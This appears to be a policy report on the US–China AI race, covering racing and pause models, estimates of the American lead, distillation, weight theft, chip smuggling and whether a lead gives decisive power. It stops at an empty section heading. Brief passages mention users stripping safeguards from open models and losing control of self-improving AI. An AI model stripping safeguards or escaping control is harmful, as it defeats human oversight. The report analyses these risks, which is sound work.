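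Safety research can also encourage recklessness, because states may deploy powerful versions of a technology that they would have held back if it were more dangerous. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, with enmity of 0.3, both states hold back their most powerful versions while each use of one carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If research brings the risk below about 17%, they deploy those versions at every stage of the race, and the total danger rises. It falls only if research then reduces the risk further. So a leader that uses its lead to make AI somewhat safer could increase the total danger if both sides then feel able to go faster.

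The follower's AI may be dangerous even if it finishes second. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. Each state then takes less care, because its own precautions benefit it less. The likely loser, usually the less careful of the two, also has more effect on the risk. Arden faced this problem when Belmark caught up and built a model with the same flaw.

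### Rivals who give up

Economists who study patents have found conditions under which followers do give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms racing to make an invention that takes a certain number of steps. In each period, a firm can take no steps, one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees its rival's progress only after the period ends.

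Suppose the patent is worth 10, one step costs 1, two steps cost 3, and the leader needs one more step. If both firms finish at the same time, the one that has done more research gets the patent. If they have done the same amount, each has an even chance.

| Leader's advantage | What the leader does | What the follower does | Leader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sprints | Sprints | 2 |
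| One step | Sprints 40% of the time | Sprints 40% of the time, otherwise drops out | 7 |
| Two steps or more | Takes the cheap, slow step | Drops out | 9 |

When the leader is two steps ahead, the follower can't catch up before the leader notices and responds, so the follower stops spending money and the leader then slows down. This is very close to what supporters of a clear lead hope for. The change is sudden, since a lead of only one step still leaves a real race. If firms could watch each other without any delay, even a tiny lead would end the race.

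Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. But in the main model of their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where progress is uncertain, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes.

China probably wouldn't drop out of an AI race for the reasons a firm drops out of a patent race. In these models the losing firm gets nothing, so a firm that falls behind saves money by stopping. But a company with the second-best AI can still sell it, and a government that expects a rival to dominate it has much more to lose than its research budget. Even in patent races, Fudenberg and colleagues found that a follower may stay in when the research has two stages and luck decides who completes the first, because one breakthrough could put it ahead.

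The leader might not slow down either. In the patent model, it slows down because the prize is fixed and slower research costs less. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes a contest in which each additional step ahead is worth more than the last. In its example, AI that is 5% better than a rival's might bring 5% more of world output or military success, while AI that is 10% better might bring 20% more. A country then has more reason to race the further ahead it gets. Recursive self-improvement could make AI like this, and a long lead would then tempt the leader to hurry when supporters of a lead expect it to stop.

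### When a government would pause for its own sake

The models discussed so far describe how careful competitors are while they race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a government would rather stop racing to superintelligence. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, so they have a position in the debate. But they publish their formulas, which makes the argument easy to check.

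Two states each choose to race or to pause. The winner of a race causes a catastrophe with probability r, which the researchers set at 15% on the basis of expert surveys. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the result depend more on luck. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−lead / σ))

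Let q be the rival's chance of winning in that case. A state whose rival pauses is better off pausing too if

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − exp(−r / σ)) × q − 1

and a state whose rival races is better off pausing alone if

C ≥ ((1 − r) × W / r) × (exp(r / σ) − 1) × q − 1

Let W be 1, so that a safe loss is worth nothing, and let σ be 0.1. If the states are level, each has an even chance of winning (q = 0.5). Each will join a pause once C reaches about 1.6, but will pause alone only if C is above 8.9. If one state leads by 0.2, the laggard's chance of winning is 12%. The leader will then pause alone once C reaches about 1.35, but the laggard won't join it until C reaches about 3.6.

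| Cost of a catastrophe, C | If the states are level | If one leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.35 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

Whether the lead helps or harms depends on C. When C is between 3.6 and 8.9, the lead makes a joint pause dependable, because the leader would stop anyway and the laggard then prefers to stop too. When C is between 1.6 and 3.6, the lead rules out a joint pause that two equal states could have managed if they trusted each other.

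Even in those middle rows, the leader's pause lowers the risk. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if both states race and about 6% if only the laggard does, because the careful leader still wins 62% of the time. The model is generous here, since a state that really stopped building superintelligence could not win the race to it. The "pause" is closer to slow and very careful development.

Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing as people become more worried about AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and the safety institutes that followed it. These are good evidence that concern has spread, but little evidence of how American or Chinese leaders would weigh a catastrophe against losing to each other, which is what C measures.

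C does not have to be very high. A value of 3.6 means that the gap between a safe loss and a catastrophe is 3.6 times the gap between a safe loss and a safe win. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would put C far higher. It is less clear whether leaders believe that racing carries anything like a 15% risk.

### What the models cannot show

Researchers choose the inputs to all these models, and different inputs can change the results a good deal. If racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, evenly matched states in the moratorium model join a pause only when C reaches 2.9, up from 1.6. But each would pause alone when C reaches 5.2, down from 8.9, because the model also assumes that racing adds less speed when it carries less risk. With the risk at 15%, doubling the technological uncertainty cuts the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Nobody has measured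 China's enmity, the decisiveness of AI research or the number of months that complete safety would take.

Some models don't include a lead, so they can't show how one affects caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which studies a race to artificial general intelligence, assumes two identical players and a fixed rate at which both learn to make AI safe. Its results may still be useful for understanding a close race.

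Most of these models also assume that neither side can change the gap in capability through attack or theft. The bargaining theory of preventive war covers attacks, but not the choice of how carefully to develop AI. In a model that combined the two, a long lead might make the leader more careful and its rival more likely to strike. Such a model could also include copying and theft.

Emery-Xu and colleagues leave espionage to future research, but note that Soviet spying probably brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. The 2013 formula gives some idea of how theft could affect an AI leader. If theft cut its lead from nine months to one, with enmity at 0.8, the time it could spend on safety would fall from more than eleven months to five or six weeks.

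## How large the American lead is and how it leaks away

Late-2026 estimates of how far American AI models are ahead of Chinese ones range from three months to a year, and most are between six and nine months. The people who make these estimates have different information and often a stake in the answer. Theoretical models of AI races, however, treat the lead as a known number.

### How far ahead American models are

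Sullivan's October 2026 estimate of about six months is a judgement. He gave no method for it, though The Harvard Crimson reports that he credited the lead largely to American access to advanced chips. At the same event, Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a think tank on American technological competitiveness, called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Dario Amodei's November estimate of 6 to 12 months at most is also a judgement, but he knows what Anthropic has built and not released, which most forecasters don't. Either a long or a short estimate could serve his interests, since a long lead makes his proposed slowdown look feasible and a short one strengthens his case for tighter chip controls.

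Moonshot released the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and said it was comparable to the best American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations interview with senior fellow Chris McGuire, reports that the American and British governments tested the model and, in a preliminary assessment, put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities. McGuire puts the overall gap at six to eight months.

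Moonshot's claim and the governments' finding can both be honest. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) notes that on the 35 tests Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. The size of the gap also depends on the subject. The Decoder reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, but found it nearly level with the best American models in mathematics and well behind them in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development.

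Epoch AI combines many tests into one index so that its results depend less on the choice of test. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, scored 145 in November 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, so the gap was almost seven months. But Epoch's margin of error for the Moonshot model extended to 147, a score an American model first passed in July. If the true score was 147, the gap was only four months.

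Estimates of the lead also depend on when they are made. Suppose a Chinese company always matches American models four months after they come out, and releases a model every five months. It is four months behind on release day and nine months behind just before its next release. An estimate from the week of a big Chinese release will therefore make the lead look much shorter than one from the week before, even though neither side's rate of progress has changed.

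| Estimate | American lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average | Index of many tests on released models |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | 8 months | Tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, some of them private |
| US and UK governments, July 2026 | About 6 months | Cyber tests of Kimi K3 |
| Sullivan, October 2026 | About 6 months | Judgement |
| Amodei, November 2026 | At most 6 to 12 months | Judgement |
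| Dan Wang, November 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Judgement |

None of the tests covers models that companies haven't released or measures how much people use each model. Parekh notes that Chinese models processed more text than American ones this year on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

### Whether the gap has grown or shrunk

Stanford's AI Index has the most dramatic estimate. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Business Today (2026) quotes the index's editors as concluding that the gap "has effectively closed". But a gap in test scores can't be converted into a lead in months. Two models can score almost the same on tests that are easy for both and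 still perform very differently on harder work.

In the spring of 2025, RAND forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. By Stanford's measure, DeepSeek's R1 had already briefly matched them in February, but on Epoch's index no Chinese model matched them in 2025.

The gap clearly shrank between 2023 and early 2025. Since then it has moved between roughly four and nine months without a steady trend. CAISI thought it was widening in the spring of 2026, and McGuire thought in July that China was holding its position. Parekh relays a report in The Information that DeepSeek researchers privately put the gap at about three to six months in October. The researchers had no obvious reason to overstate their progress in private, though they can't see unreleased American models either.

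If AI progress has sped up since the summer, as Amodei believes, the same gap in months is now a larger gap in ability.

### The gap in computing power

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method as Epoch AI:

H100 equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak speed ÷ the H100's peak speed)

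Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also nearly seven times as powerful on average, so its output would equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's 880,000. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*), or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. The real gap is probably larger, because these figures are based on peak speed, which doesn't account for Huawei's much less mature software.

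Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch thinks that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

These figures compare two manufacturers. To compare countries, analysts also have to count other chipmakers and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent, and those quantities are uncertain. Sullivan said China makes about 4% as many chips as Nvidia but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. At 40%, the American advantage would be 2.5 to 1, compared with the 9 to 1 behind Parrack's proposal for slowing down. Sullivan's figure looks high. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian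 account of a South China Morning Post story, puts China's access to foreign cloud computing in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s. Together with Huawei's output for the year, that is about 8% of Nvidia's. Smuggled chips and other Chinese makers would have to add about four times that much to reach 40%, unless Sullivan was counting something else.

Satellite images offer a check on part of this. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so they counted the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and estimated that the four buildings with dense cooling could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Moving fans and a plume of vapour suggested which buildings were running. They used Epoch's own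 estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The full range is about 3% to 12%, so Horinger would still be much smaller even if the estimate were far off. The analysis found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which is expected to remain far behind Colossus until at least 2028. However, pictures of data centres in Inner Mongolia don't show chips rented elsewhere.

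### Ideas and people

Chinese models stay close despite having much less compute behind them, partly because China has talented researchers and partly because American companies can't keep their discoveries secret for long. OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did much the same thing, and published the method. Once a rival knows that an approach works, it knows where to look, even if nobody leaks the details.

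Researchers who change jobs take the details with them. Freedom Frequency's Dan Wang writes that higher pay and better access to chips still draw many Chinese researchers to American companies. But the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford figures in The Next Web. tilmanr and Schaeffer list returning staff as one source of Chinese capability.

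When a new idea spreads, the lead it created can disappear, perhaps within months, but the follower still needs chips to test the idea and train models with it. Nobody has measured how many months of the gap China closes by adopting American ideas. DeepSeek's R1 is one striking case, but its four-month gap is the smallest in Epoch's record.

### Distillation

Distillation is easier to detect because the follower has to send the better model many questions, often through accounts under false names, and American companies can look for this activity in their records. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

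If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, they would total 32 billion tokens, around a thousandth of the tens of trillions used to pretrain a frontier model. But the copied answers are far more valuable than ordinary text because they show a model how to reason through hard problems and use tools, which companies otherwise pay heavily to teach. The count also includes only exchanges with Anthropic's own models, from accounts it caught.

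McGuire thinks distillation lets a company skip a significant part of training, but not all of it, at almost no cost. He notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes in a similar style. This is some evidence that Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude, though a model could pick up some of the habit from the many Claude conversations on the internet. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation plausibly has a significant influence and deserves attention partly because companies can do something about it.

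The best estimate of how much distillation narrows the American lead comes from DeepSeek, whose researchers thought in October that the lead could grow to nine months if American companies shut off distillation completely. If the lead is otherwise three to six months, distillation would be narrowing it by three to six months. This is an informal guess, but the researchers know how they train their models.

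Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much harder since September. Chinese researchers say the newest American models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and leave a statistical fingerprint in their text. A simpler defence is to keep a model private, since distillation requires querying it. A follower also can't use distillation to surpass the model it copies without doing research of its own.

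### Stolen models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A 2024 RAND report described five levels of security for protecting weights. The first would stop amateurs, the third would stop most criminal gangs and insiders, and the fifth would stop the most capable governments making a top-priority effort. RAND thought reaching the fifth level would take years and require government help.

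Two years later the companies still seem far from being able to withstand an attack by a state. Parrack wrote in October 2026 that they were not on track to do so, and Amodei gave protection against theft as one reason for delaying Anthropic's next model. Outside evaluators were still finding weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system three weeks after it resumed training in October.

Theft is the fastest way to lose a lead, since a thief could erase nearly all of it in a day. Stolen model weights are a finished product, unlike the atomic bomb plans that Soviet spies took, which their country still had to turn into a bomb. But the thief needs chips to run the model, and a country with much less compute than the leader could run far fewer copies. The weights alone also don't show how the leader trained the model, so the gap could reopen with the leader's next model unless the thief stole the research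 as well or stole the next model too. No government has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but one that succeeded would keep quiet.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chips leak more slowly, because someone has to buy, move and install each one. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic's May paper. Epoch puts the price of a recent Nvidia chip at roughly $40,000. If all the money had gone on such chips, at 2.5 H100 equivalents each, the total would be

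($2.5 billion ÷ $40,000) × 2.5 ≈ 156,000 H100 equivalents

or nearly two Horingers. Servers contain other expensive parts, so the true number would be lower, but one smuggling ring could still have supplied as much computing power as one of China's largest data centres.

Washington could also let China buy the chips by loosening its export rules. If it allowed the export of three million H200s, an older Nvidia chip, in one year, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But Parekh reports that Nvidia announced in November that it was halting sales to China, and Beijing has been blocking imports to make companies buy Chinese chips.

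Renting chips has become more important recently, because American law covered their sale but not their remote use. Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips from data centres outside China, according to The Information, and those chips were vital in training Kimi K3. The White House says some of them were banned chips in Thailand. ServerNews gives a forecast that foreign cloud access will reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, almost three times this year's figure.

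That forecast predates a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil now need an American licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users, and existing sites have 90 days to get one. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal in Indonesia.

If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a laboratory that lost three quarters of its chips would work at roughly half its old speed (√0.25 = 0.5) and fall another six months behind each year. Rented chips are therefore a large leak, but the United States can close much of it within months, which it can't do with a stolen model or a published idea. Some companies will presumably still rent through intermediaries.

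### Open weights

When a company publishes its model's weights, anyone can download them without having to steal them. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that from January to May 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch's index, up slightly from three months in an earlier analysis. So any country, company or criminal group with enough chips can run AI that is a few months behind the best closed models.

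Open models do little to close China's gap with the United States directly, because Chinese companies make most of the best ones themselves. The gap would narrow more if a leading American company published its best model. Open models mainly affect everyone else, so a leader that pauses has to consider every group that can download a recent one. Users can also remove the safeguards fairly easily. McGuire worries about this kind of access once open models can break into companies' networks by themselves, as Anthropic's Mythos can. Hardware limits the spread somewhat, since the open model Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and runs mostly on American-made chips in the cloud.

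### Does the lead grow by itself?

Anthropic expects the American lead to reinforce itself because "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". More compute lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Recursive self-improvement would strengthen this effect, and some evidence suggests that it has begun. An outside group found in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

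The United States also far outspends China on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, Brookings reports. Those who expect followers to keep up argue that such spending has produced only a small lead. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, but the American lead was 2.7% on Stanford's measure. McGuire worries that American companies might no longer be able to justify the expense if rivals can copy the results for free.

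Both effects can operate together, and what matters is which is stronger. Let G be the lead in months, A the months the leader gains each year from having more chips, g the yearly rate at which AI-run research makes a lead grow, and c the yearly rate at which the follower copies it away:

change in the lead per year = A + (g − c) × G

If copying is the stronger, the lead settles at A ÷ (c − g). If compounding is at least as strong, the lead never settles. With an invented value of six months a year for A:

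| Copying, c | Compounding, g | Where the lead settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 6 months |
| 0.6 | 0 | 10 months |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 12 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | It keeps growing |

A modest change in each rate can lengthen a six-month lead to several years. This is why Anthropic thinks closing the loopholes could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, and why a steady gap so far is poor evidence about the future.

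The record so far suggests that copying has outweighed compounding. The United States has had several times China's compute, yet the gap has stayed around seven months, as the equation predicts when c is well above g. But AI began to do a large share of AI research only recently, so g may have been close to zero for most of that time. A follower that can rent the leader's best model also gets part of the leader's acceleration, and Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories use American models as research assistants.

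The crackdowns of late 2026 should help settle the matter. If copying has been holding the gap at six or seven months, Chinese models released in 2027 should fall to around nine months behind, as DeepSeek's researchers expect, and then stay there. If the American lead is starting to compound, the gap should keep widening past nine months. If the gap barely changes, either China's own research is stronger than its critics think or its companies have found other ways to copy American models.

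Washington and the American laboratories shut off rented chips and distillation at almost the same time, so the effects of the two will be hard to separate. Comparing companies would help, because Moonshot relied heavily on foreign data centres and should suffer more from the new rule than a company that trains on Huawei's chips. Evaluators could also check whether Chinese models fall behind fastest in the skills they had copied most, such as writing software. They could report the gap in ability as well as in months. The most useful missing number is how much AI now speeds up research inside Chinese laboratories. Outsiders have begun to measure this at Anthropic, but no comparable figure is public for DeepSeek or Moonshot.

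## Whether a lead in AI would become decisive power

If the American lead does start to compound, its effect on other countries depends on whether better AI would give the United States power over them. Many supporters of a lead hope that the leader could impose safety rules on everybody. Those who expect rivals to attack think the rivals would otherwise lose everything. Both groups assume that a big enough lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage, which is the power to get one's way against all rivals and keep doing so.

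If a lead in AI would not become decisive power, rivals have less reason to attack the leader, but the lead also protects the leader less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) point out that losing a race would then be much less frightening, because the winner could not dominate the other countries, at least if they acted together, and they might catch up later. The leader could still use its time ahead to make its own AI safe, but it could not make its rivals do the same.

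### The case that a lead would be decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view that a lead in AI would become decisive power, using quotations from people who hold it. One of the paper's authors, Andrea Miotti, runs ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. On this view, AI first takes over AI research, so progress no longer has to wait for human experts and the leader keeps pulling further ahead. The leader then uses its AI for weapons and cyber operations. Finally, it disarms its rivals, or threatens to, and shuts down their AI programmes for good.

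The first stage might make a lead of a few months enough for decisive power, because the faster AI improves, the bigger the gap in ability after the same number of months. Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if one side had roughly human-level AI and the other had AI far beyond that level.

Amadori and colleagues recall that Anthropic once made a similar prediction to investors, telling them that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". At the end of 2026, Chinese models are still only about six to nine months behind. The prediction was about later models, so it could still come true, but Anthropic had an incentive to make it because it was raising money.

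For the second stage, supporters of this view list new biological weapons, coordinated swarms of drones, better missile defences and automated factories that could produce all of these in huge numbers. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the only country to have superintelligence with the Conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The Spanish were also helped by smallpox and many thousands of local allies, so that conquest is not a clear example of what better technology can do on its own.

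A lead in AI would probably give a country an advantage in cyber operations first, because they don't need factories. Once an AI can break into networks, its owner can run as many copies as it has chips for. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars involving the countries with the best hackers, cyberattacks have seldom done severe damage to a chosen target. Those attacks depended on scarce human experts, and AI could remove that limit. It could also help defenders find and fix their weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

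### What defeating nuclear retaliation would require

Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". This claim is the hardest part of the case to make. To dominate a nuclear-armed country, the leading country would have to destroy, disable or intercept nearly all its weapons, because a single surviving missile could kill millions of people.

Suppose Belmark has 100 missile launchers mounted on trucks, and Arden has the same chance p of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none survives is

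p¹⁰⁰

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Real attempts would not be independent. A trick that fooled Arden's sensors could save many launchers at once, and a successful attack on Belmark's command network could stop all of them from firing. But Arden could never rehearse the whole attack, so it would not know whether its chance of success was 99.9% or 95%.

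AI can search satellite pictures for mobile launchers much faster than people can. The launchers keep moving, however. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and in that time a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 25 kilometres. Ignoring roads and hills, it could be anywhere in an area of

π × 25² ≈ 1,960 square kilometres

If one warhead wrecks every truck within five kilometres, it covers about 79 square kilometres, so Arden would need at least 25 warheads for each truck. It would need far fewer if it could follow the trucks continuously and redirect its missiles in flight. That would take a great many satellites or drones. AI could help design them, but Arden would still have to build and launch them. Belmark could also keep its trucks in tunnels and send out decoys.

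Submarines are harder still to find. Light and radio waves don't travel far in seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. AI may be better than people at recognizing a submarine's faint sound in a noisy ocean, but only if a sensor is close enough to record it. An attacker would have to follow every missile submarine at sea and sink them all at nearly the same moment. This would be much harder for China than for the United States. The American navy has 14 very quiet missile submarines, while China has about six noisier ones and relies more on land-based missiles.

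Arden would also have to deal with Belmark's warning systems. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and radars then track the missile, which may give Belmark time to fire before its own missiles are hit. Arden could try to blind the sensors or cut Belmark's leaders off from their forces. But if the sensors failed during a crisis, Belmark might take that as the start of an attack and launch its missiles.

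Missile defences could stop some of the weapons that survived. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend its territory against long-range missiles. If it fired four at each warhead to be fairly sure of a hit, it could engage 11 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had at least 600. If China could launch them all, the United States would need at least 2,400 interceptors. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That might happen eventually, but China would see the factories being built and could add warheads and cheap decoys in the meantime.

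Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered these routes in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and concluded that AI is unlikely to give an attacker the near certainty it would need. James Fearon's doubts about invading a nuclear-armed country support the same conclusion. Neither argument rules out a breakthrough that nobody has thought of, which believers in superintelligence expect.

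Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried, partly because AI could do harm even without making a successful attack possible. They cite a 2018 study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn to argue that a country's belief that its rival can find its weapons may be enough to cause harm. The country might then keep its missiles ready to fire immediately and act on signals it would once have checked first. A lead in AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely long before it gave any country dominance.

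### Why better AI may not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the first stage of the argument is incomplete. There may be no level of AI that would let a country defeat a rival just one level below, though people who expect a decisive advantage seem to assume there is. Perhaps a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 28. If dominance requires a gap of 15 levels, a six-month lead is decisive only when progress reaches 2.5 levels a month, and a rival that stole the level 29 model would be safe again the next day.

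The levels are imaginary, but in practice a follower that stays close may have little to fear even from a superintelligent rival, so anything that helps it stay close, including theft and distillation, also protects it from domination. Recursive self-improvement could still open a large gap very quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that very fast progress also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country has the advantage.

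Armed forces also need weapons in large numbers, and those take time to make. If Arden's AI designs a much better drone, the number Arden can build before Belmark's AI designs one as good is roughly

extra drones = lead in months × drones built per month

If Arden has a nine-month lead and builds 10,000 drones a month, the lead gives it 90,000 drones. If it needed a million more than Belmark to win, it would need a lead of more than eight years, or factories about 11 times as productive. The follower may also start with more industry. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so it could still win with a somewhat worse design by building more of them.

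The need for numbers makes it harder for a leader to pause for safety and still be strong enough to enforce rules on other countries afterwards. If Arden had far more chips than Belmark, it could at least run many copies of its existing, tested models in its factories while it studied the new one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how doubts about decisive power affect the decision to race. Each country gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. They first set the value of racing alone at 4, then lower it to 3 because winning may not bring dominance, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers racing is still never worse than holding back, because it gets a country the same 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So their case against racing also depends on their other claims,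 that restraint makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

### Spreading a technology or inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people pay too much attention to which country invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies used throughout the economy, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power mainly through how widely countries adopt them. Wide adoption depends on having many ordinary engineers and technicians who can adapt the technology to local needs.

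One of Ding's cases is the late 19th century, when the United States pulled ahead even though Germany had the best chemical industry. He attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through many American industries, and to the country's broad training of mechanical engineers. A theory that credits the leading inventor would predict that Germany gained the most.

New technologies can take decades to spread. Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only reached about half around 1920. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and machines to get the full benefit. Ding and Allan Dafoe found that electricity changed armed forces in a similarly broad and gradual way, so they doubt that AI advances will quickly lead to military dominance.

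If AI follows this pattern, a six-to-nine-month lead in models matters much less than how well each country uses AI over the next ten or twenty years. It isn't obvious which country that favours. China's planners have made adoption their goal, but in 2023 Ding found that China was worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them.

The strongest reply is that AI might speed up its own adoption. Factories needed trained electricians to adopt electricity, but an AI that can do an engineer's job can itself help redesign a factory, and a country with nine times the chips could run about nine times as many of these AI engineers. That would shorten the delay caused by a shortage of skilled people. Construction, mining and weapons testing would still take time, though perhaps less than before. Ding's history is therefore good evidence that a country would not gain sudden dominance from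 AI that helps human workers, but weaker evidence about AI that replaces most of them.

### Mythos Preview and the advantage of finding flaws first

Two American advances in 2026 give some idea of how much power an early lead brings. The first was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April because it could find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. The partners could find and fix flaws in their own software before anyone else had a comparable model. An intelligence agency with access could have used the model to break into foreign networks.

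These two uses conflict. When a software company fixes a flaw, the flaw can no longer be used to break into foreign computers that run the same software. A country that wants to keep using a flaw secretly has to leave its own companies exposed to anyone else who finds it.

The head start probably lasted about half a year. Government testers judged that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities in July. If they were right, it was at the American level of around January, before Mythos Preview. If the gap stayed the same, a Chinese model would have matched Mythos Preview in about October. Six months is enough time to fix a lot of important software, though equipment whose owners never install the fixes would remain open to attack for much longer. Six months is also enough time to steal a lot of secrets, but nothing public suggests that Washington used the model to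 force another government to do anything.

The clearest foreign reaction came from US allies responding to American control over access to the best models. In June, Washington tightened access to Anthropic's top models, days before G7 leaders met in France. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*, called European independence in AI "the obsession" of that week. The headline of Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) refers to the fear that Washington could turn off AI that other countries depend on. In October, Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, wrote that the brief shutoff had increased Europe's desire for its own AI.

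If Europe built its own frontier models, the leader would have more competitors to watch before it could risk slowing down. This would be far from preventive action, but it could still make a lead less useful for safety.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

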